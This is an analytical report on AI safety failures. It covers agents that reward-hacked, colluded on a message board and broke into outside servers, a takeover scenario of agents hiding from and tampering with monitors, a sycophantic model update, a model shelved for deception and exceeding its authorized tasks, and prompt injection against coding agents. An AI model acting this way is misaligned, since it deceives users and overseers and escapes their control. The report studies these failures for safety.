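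OpenAI's evidence does not show how much training contributed. The company observed a rise during one run but reports no comparison run without the broken tasks. Any capable model stuck on an impossible task might have found the same opening. OpenAI says only that the earlier reinforcement "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents.

Normalization of deviance describes only part of this process. As at NASA, a departure that ended well made the next one more likely. But nobody at OpenAI reviewed and accepted the rewarded shortcuts, many of which the company found only when it searched its records after the break-in.

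### Precedent, conformity or a common cause

"Peers doing it" describes conformity, in which an agent does what others around it are doing, rather than precedent, in which it relies on a past decision. But the agents might have made the same choice without influencing one another, since nearly all of them ran on the same model, faced similar tasks and held the same mistaken belief about the scorer.

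Participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The others may have followed the crowd, or they may have seen that a plan useful to all of them now worked. The reasons in METR's table slightly favor the second explanation, because 97 of the 100 agents wanted something from the attack for their own purposes. But the table has no category for "others are doing it", so it cannot show how often agents used that excuse.

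Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same model the same tasks and varying whether the board showed none, a few, or nearly all of the other agents attacking. If the share of agents that joined rose with the number of peers attacking while the usefulness of the attack stayed the same, conformity would be the better explanation. METR could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

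The evidence that agents took direction from one another is firmer. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorized communication.

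### An accident, a security failure or a warning

FAI's think-tank commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that even flawless management could not prevent every accident. On this view, the incident was a failure of the kind any complex system eventually produces, and society should learn from it. The commentary's model for doing so is the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that disabled about 6,000 computers in 1988 and led to the founding of a national computer emergency team.

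The two August reports, published nine days after the commentary, weaken its main claim. OpenAI's management was far from flawless, since its staff had seen at least three warnings. The company also estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, ordinary monitoring might have stopped the accident, so it is a poor example of an unavoidable one.

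In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) attribute the attack mainly to failures of security and organization. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it and that OpenAI had not adopted them. They blame a "move fast and break things" attitude at AI companies, and admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They think control is still an unsolved problem, because more capable agents will need better methods, but they expect extra money to do more good when spent on control than on research into giving models the right goals.

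OpenAI's later tests offer some support for this view. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in a public product, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The tests were preliminary, and a small rate can still matter when tens of thousands of agents run at once. There is less evidence about the company's culture. Production pressure may have influenced the June 27 advice or the quick restart in July, but neither August report mentions a deadline or a rival in connection with either decision.

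Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more worried about the agents themselves. Writing in a personal capacity, she judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, tamper with the systems meant to detect it, and then recruit newer models as the company handed them more of its work. She expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. Her "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and it depends on future agents being both able and inclined to hide.

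These two views differ most on concealment. METR found that the agents put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer but rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Kapoor and Narayanan find it somewhat reassuring that the agents hid their traces badly, because this suggests that warning signs will appear well before serious harm. Cotra argues that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool humans, so the next incident may give less warning. A single incident cannot show which view is right, but it would help to know whether agents' ability to conceal their actions is improving faster than companies' ability to detect it.

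### When to stop a test

The warnings of May and June would have been useful only if someone had been required to act on them. OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of behavior staff must report, who joins the response and who may stop a run. The list includes unauthorized coordination between agents, so staff would now have to escalate an observation like the one in May.

OpenAI has also changed how it handles alerts. Monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, whereas NASA did not accept it as one when engineers objected to Challenger's launch or wanted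 pictures of Columbia's wing.

How well this works will depend partly on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI does not report. If most alerts turn out to be harmless, responders may start to assume the next one is too, and 30 minutes leaves them little time to check. OpenAI has at least shown that it will accept some delay. After the incident, it paused some of its work on models and postponed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios.

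## AI companies' safety rules from release to release

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The companies adopted these rules voluntarily and have revised them many times. A company may revise its rules because it has learned something or because it has grown used to risk.

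### Four conditions from earlier disasters

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies show four conditions that preceded the loss of Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Production pressure comes from competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China. Past success reassures people, so each model that causes no visible disaster makes the next, more capable one easier to approve. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers and product teams work separately, so a worrying test result may never influence a release. Independent oversight is weak because companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, and most people qualified to check the companies work for them.

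The paper supports these claims mainly with general studies and the public resignations of safety researchers, and it does not examine any release decision in detail. There is more direct evidence for some of them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, down from months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to believe that its models do not have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals their developers did not intend. The first is experience with earlier Anthropic models, but the other three concern training and current tests, and the company lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

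Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an outside trust that appoints some of the company's directors must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues use the 737 MAX to show how oversight can weaken. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

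Boeing originally intended its MCAS software to act only in rare situations, when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave the software more control and let it rely on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

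Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification.

The expansion of MCAS resembles the widening limits on O-ring damage, but Boeing made these changes before airlines flew the aircraft, so it had no long run of safe flights to reassure it. The case is better evidence about production pressure and oversight than about normalization. The comparison with AI is also limited because the FAA could at least legally refuse certification, whereas AI safety frameworks began as voluntary promises.

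### How to tell learning from drift

Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that ended in disaster, and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same conditions lead to failure. They also concede their evidence about AI companies is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Resignations and revised rules could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

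One proposed test, which its proposers have not yet carried out, could partly distinguish learning from drift. If companies were learning, their revisions would follow new safety information, and their thresholds would become stricter or more precise. If they were drifting, revisions would follow competitors' moves, the language would become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals would become harder to remove.

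To judge whether competition led a company to change a safety rule, an investigator has to examine the content of the change and how well the stated reason explains it. The date alone is not enough. If rivals make two notable releases a month at random times, about 84% of all dates fall within two weeks of a release, so an investigator could link almost any revision to a competitor. The direction of the change is not enough either, because a company can loosen a rule that experience showed to be useless, or tighten one because a rival did so first.

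### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. It has since published eight revisions, the latest in July 2026. The table summarizes the main changes and the reasons Anthropic gave for them in its public notes and changelog. The last column shows whether each change required more or less of the company.

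| Version | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | Looser |
| 2.0 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself triggers stronger safeguards | The same ability triggers more tests | At the levels first considered, it did not need those safeguards | Looser |
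| 2.0 | No threshold for advancing AI research | New threshold | AI progress could outrun safety testing | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels | Looser |
| 2.1 | No threshold for helping state weapons programs | New threshold | To clarify which models need still stronger safeguards | Tighter |
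| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, with narrow exceptions | Company plans, plus stricter advice for the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone | A careful company that paused alone could leave careless rivals ahead | Looser |
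| 3.0 | No regular public report on overall risk | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Transparency and accountability | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Unclear definition of doubled AI progress | The definition covers AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity | Clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust has no power over outside reviews | The trust can request reviews and must approve reviewers | None given | Tighter |
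| 3.3, May 2026 | Earlier threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Revised threshold | To match the threat more closely | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance receive unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees receive them | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | Looser |
| 3.4 | No duty to disclose redactions | Anthropic must disclose them | None given | Tighter |

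Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy after a review found four ways the company had fallen short of the previous version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between rounds. In one area, it had not designed its tests to keep a required sixfold margin between current models and dangerous ones, and the new version dropped that requirement. The new version also clarified an ambiguity that had led to the third shortfall. The fourth was that tests lacked some basic techniques, and it was the only shortfall Anthropic addressed mainly by changing its practice.

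NASA's standards also changed to fit what was already happening. But Anthropic disclosed its shortfalls and gave reasons that outsiders can dispute, including that nobody could yet calculate the sixfold margin with confidence. Those are plausible lessons from a first year of use, although companies usually find it easier to conclude that a rule was badly written than that they should have followed it.

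The timing of version 2.2 is harder to explain as learning. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which does not require anyone to steal the model. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic cited no new finding and could have made it months earlier, so the approaching launch probably prompted the change.

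### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* weakened the policy's central promise. An earlier version had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which the current version lacks. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals in building highly capable models, or when all the rivals at that level have strong safety measures. It says it remains free to pause at other times.

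Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

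Anthropic's concern about rivals was a forecast, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen". The unclear test results are real safety information, but they do not obviously favor a looser rule. In 2025 Anthropic had responded to the same kind of uncertainty by applying stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Rivals have also become more important in Anthropic's policy over time. In 2023 the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer. In 2024 a footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 competition had shaped the structure of the whole policy. Barkett and colleagues expect drift to lead to this kind of entrenchment.

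However, this was an open rule change, unlike a series of waivers. Anthropic's policy requires a record only of differences from the previous version. The July 2026 comparison therefore shows what changed since May, just as a NASA reviewer saw how new damage differed from the last damage accepted. Critics could more easily judge how far the policy has moved if Anthropic compared each version with the first.

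### A threshold that Anthropic did declare

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be used to check whether looser wording led to looser conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one based on AI doubling the pace of AI progress.

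Two clarifications made the new threshold harder to cross. In April Anthropic specified that the threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it added that AI assistance would not meet the threshold if it only made up for a slowdown from other causes.

Outside reviewers then questioned Anthropic's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging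 Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic would probably not have made this announcement if it had revised the definition to avoid ever meeting it. But the announcement has milder consequences than it would have had under earlier versions of the policy, which required specific safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. The current version relies mostly on planned measures and published assessments, and it requires an outside review if Anthropic redacts important parts of a report.

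Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Nonbinding goals have sometimes worked too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months before the target date. But a voluntary delay happens only if the company's leaders want it, whereas the original policy was meant to hold even if they did not.

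### OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a separate document on legal requirements and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The last two rows of the table show practices and proposals from 2026.

| Date | Old rule or practice | New rule or practice | Stated reason | Effect |
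|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Release only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release a "high" capability model if safeguards sufficiently minimize severe harm | Clearer guidance and requirements | Looser |
| April 2025 | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Handle it through terms of service and monitoring | Sharper focus on the most important risks | Looser |
| April 2025 | No provision for rivals' releases | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The overall level of risk may have changed | Looser |
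| After July 2026 | Heavy reliance on isolated test environments | Monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools | Isolation had failed to contain the agents | Tighter |
| September 2026 | No general requirement to document safety before continuing a training run | OpenAI argues that such documentation should be required | Models have entered a new era of capability | Tighter, if adopted |

The first change is smaller than it looks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but in the beta version of the framework that rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates a model's capability and then judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI no longer requires every model to meet a fixed rating, but a model with a dangerous capability and strong safeguards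 could have been acceptable under either version.

The clause about rivals is a clearer loosening, although OpenAI attached conditions to it. The company would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes version 2 as having stronger requirements, but this clause lets OpenAI weaken them. OpenAI published the new version one day before it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

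The changes of 2026 followed safety information more closely. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) lists wider monitoring and restrictions on internet access among the changes. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the documentation in the table's last row, but described full safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) as an aspiration.

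Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the second version, in February 2025, the company strengthened its security guidance but noted that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In the third version, in September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. The two companies had much the same public evidence about a similar risk, so that evidence alone does not explain why they chose differently.

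Under the test Barkett and colleagues propose, the clauses tied to rivals' actions at all three companies suggest drift, while OpenAI's changes since July 2026 suggest learning. Several other revisions fit neither pattern, because they came when the company had just fallen short of a rule or when a rule was about to constrain its own launch. NASA similarly signed its 1983 waiver for the booster joints less than a week before a flight. The test needs a category for such changes. It would also help if companies stated in advance what finding would justify loosening a rule. None of the reasons Anthropic gave for loosening its rules was a result it had named beforehand.

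### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Safety frameworks cover only the gravest risks, so they played little part in a well-documented case in which OpenAI put favorable numbers ahead of its testers' unease. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

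The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the update, it did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but they had no launch test that measured it. Given the good results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

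Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about the cold before Challenger's launch either. At OpenAI, however, the fault itself could improve the results that supported launching, because users rate a model more highly when it flatters them. Testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result.

The case is weak evidence of normalization because it involved one decision, and OpenAI's account does not describe a series of accepted exceptions. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. Their success may have made the usual review seem sufficient, but OpenAI does not give this as a reason.

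Afterward the company said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. It promised to test for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer an early trial to users willing to give feedback. It also said it would announce small changes. It had not announced this one because it expected the update to be subtle.

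### The release that OpenAI stopped

Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

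OpenAI gave up a planned release in a highly competitive market because of its own tests, before the public had used the model. This is strong evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine what a company releases. NASA, by contrast, launched Columbia without resolving the foam loss on STS-112.

But the decision does not show that OpenAI has solved the problem behind the GPT-4o update. This time the model failed its tests, so nobody had to defend an unquantified worry against favorable results. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, with the same pass marks, the delay worked as intended. Outsiders would need both sets of results to check this. The decision also came only two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and investigators of the Columbia accident warned that extra care after a disaster tends to fade.

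### Three dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, less than two weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

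The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence cannot show whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule. AI companies have good reasons to protect some information, and safety researchers can mishandle it like anyone else. But even if OpenAI is right about the breach, the researchers could be right about how the firings affected their colleagues. Employees can fall silent even when nobody has been fired, as Thiokol's engineers did at the end of the Challenger teleconference.

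OpenAI could make its account easier to believe by publishing the rule and showing that it had treated comparable breaches unrelated to safety the same way. Outsiders could survey staff anonymously to measure whether they had become less willing to object to a launch. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it provides little evidence of what happens to an employee who disagrees with how managers interpret a result.

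### Fresh evidence and written replies

Barkett and colleagues recommend that each new generation of models have its own safety evidence, regardless of how earlier models performed. They would also release models in stages and require evidence of safety before each stage, so that nobody has to prove a model is dangerous to stop its release. GPT-6.1 Astra shows the value of separate evidence for each generation, because a good record for the previous model would not have revealed the new one's faults.

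Anthropic's policy goes some way toward this. The company must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model it has already analyzed publicly. Because the baseline moves only when Anthropic publishes an analysis, a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new one. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and good evidence can be slow to collect. The company supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, and reported that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. New evidence can also mislead, as the user trial of GPT-4o did.

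A second recommendation is for companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone other than the managers responsible for the release date. In April 2025, OpenAI would then have had to explain why it gave good ratings more weight than its testers' unease, and someone might have noticed that flattery could produce those ratings.

Anthropic lets employees report possible violations of its policy anonymously, investigates the reports and gives its board quarterly updates. This channel would miss dangerous decisions that comply with the rules, like those Vaughan described at NASA. Staff comments on Risk Reports are more useful for catching such decisions, because they cover the company's reasoning and reach the chief executive, the board and the trust. The policy does not promise the commenters a reply. Replying formally to every comment would create more paperwork,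 so a company would do better to reserve formal replies for objections that could stop a release.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much the terms of access matter. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. With this access, METR publicly questioned whether the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

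Amodei proposes going further by placing evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them. Barkett and colleagues also want evaluators not to depend on the companies for access or money. As long as a company can choose its reviewers and end their access, the reviewers have a reason to be tactful. Unlike the independent technical authority proposed for NASA after Columbia, these reviewers cannot refuse a waiver. They can only publish their disagreement and hope that someone with authority acts on it.

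Incident reporting could spread warnings beyond the company that first sees them. Barkett and colleagues suggest following aviation, which has public investigations like those of the NTSB and an anonymous, no-fault system in which pilots and others report safety problems. California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but small warnings may never qualify as critical. The notes that OpenAI's agents left on a shared server in May 2026 had done no visible harm, but another company that read about them could have checked its own servers.

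Employees are the most likely to notice near misses, but they may hesitate to report details their employer considers confidential, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. Aviation's reporting system, which NASA runs, protects people from penalties for most unintentional violations they report promptly. AI companies or legislators would have to offer similar protection for employees to describe near misses freely.

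## Developers who stop checking their coding agents

Coding agents write software, run commands and change files on a developer's computer, and programmers now decide many times a day how closely to watch them. Two checks limit the harm agents can do. The agent asks permission before it acts, and a person reviews the code before it goes into the product. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or modified a file.

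Reviewing an agent's code and checking its commands before approving them catch different mistakes. A command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care with code did not carry over to commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

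Claude Code lets users turn off permission requests, so a developer who does so may not break any written rule. When standards slip, they are often ones the developer set for themselves.

### From reading requests to turning them off

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from coding agents. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

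Some developers go further and stop the permission requests from appearing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), half of the active users of the tool's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

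A developer may write such a rule with one harmless Python script in mind, but it also covers any script the agent writes later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options widen what the user trusts without drawing attention to the change.

Reading a request doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those, and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

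### Waiting for a costly attack

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's term to this growing trust. Rehberger starts from the computer security principle that a language model's output is unreliable, so other software should check it before it has any effect. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Companies keep giving agents more power to act even though researchers continue to demonstrate such attacks.

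Usually nothing goes wrong, so people lower their guard because "it worked last time", and temporary shortcuts become the norm. Rehberger writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Commenting on his essay, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm.

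A record without serious harm is even less reassuring here than it was for the space shuttle's rubber seals, because an attacker can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. Rehberger has less support for the claim that companies have drifted away from his security principle. He points out that they sell agents while warning customers that an agent might compromise their computers. This suggests that the companies know about the risk, but it doesn't show that they ever followed the principle.

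Models have also become harder to hijack. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models running with an automated safety check, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check, 5.8% of attempts succeeded. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation. He had predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, and says he would like to be proved wrong. He doubts that any automated check of this kind could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to install a malicious package before running the tests.

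### More automatic approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how habits change as people gain experience with Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, The Decoder reports. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) versus 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent.

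Interruptions could have risen even if experienced users objected to the agent's actions no more often than beginners. A user who reviews every request can refuse a bad action, but after turning requests off has to interrupt to stop it. Turns that run without approvals may also contain more work, and so more to object to.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These figures suggest that developers do much of their watching to get the right software rather than to prevent damage, though risky commands may simply be rarer.

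### Fewer comments on more code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests, meaning proposed code changes that the company accepts. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there and found that the company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The table shows how review changed:

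| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. This could have happened without reviewers becoming more complacent. They were under direct production pressure, because the same amount of attention now had to cover much more code.

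The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal and that the reversal rate doesn't show whether code is becoming harder to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar change in open-source AI projects. People still reviewed about 80% of code changes with no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026 they wrote only 46% as many comments per line on those changes, and 36% as many on changes with traces of AI. A manager who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the decline. Some of the decline may be harmless, since routine code needs less discussion.

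Other companies have openly abandoned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This is at least an open change to the rules, unlike silently approving code that nobody has read.

### Complacency or efficient supervision

Developers may stop paying attention out of complacency, because almost every request turns out to be harmless. The NTSB suggested a similar explanation for why the Bedford pilots skipped their control checks.

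The best evidence for this is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits the idea that people get used to approving. But even early in a session, more than four out of five testers approved the command, so fatigue during the session cannot be the main cause. Some testers may already have had the habit, and others may not have understood the command. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects.

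Awareness of the danger doesn't seem to help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of problems they hear about and the number of actions they approve.

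On the efficient-supervision reading, developers have moved their attention to where it does more good. Anthropic argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* also describes a shift from personal inspection to proof that the agent supplies, such as passing tests.

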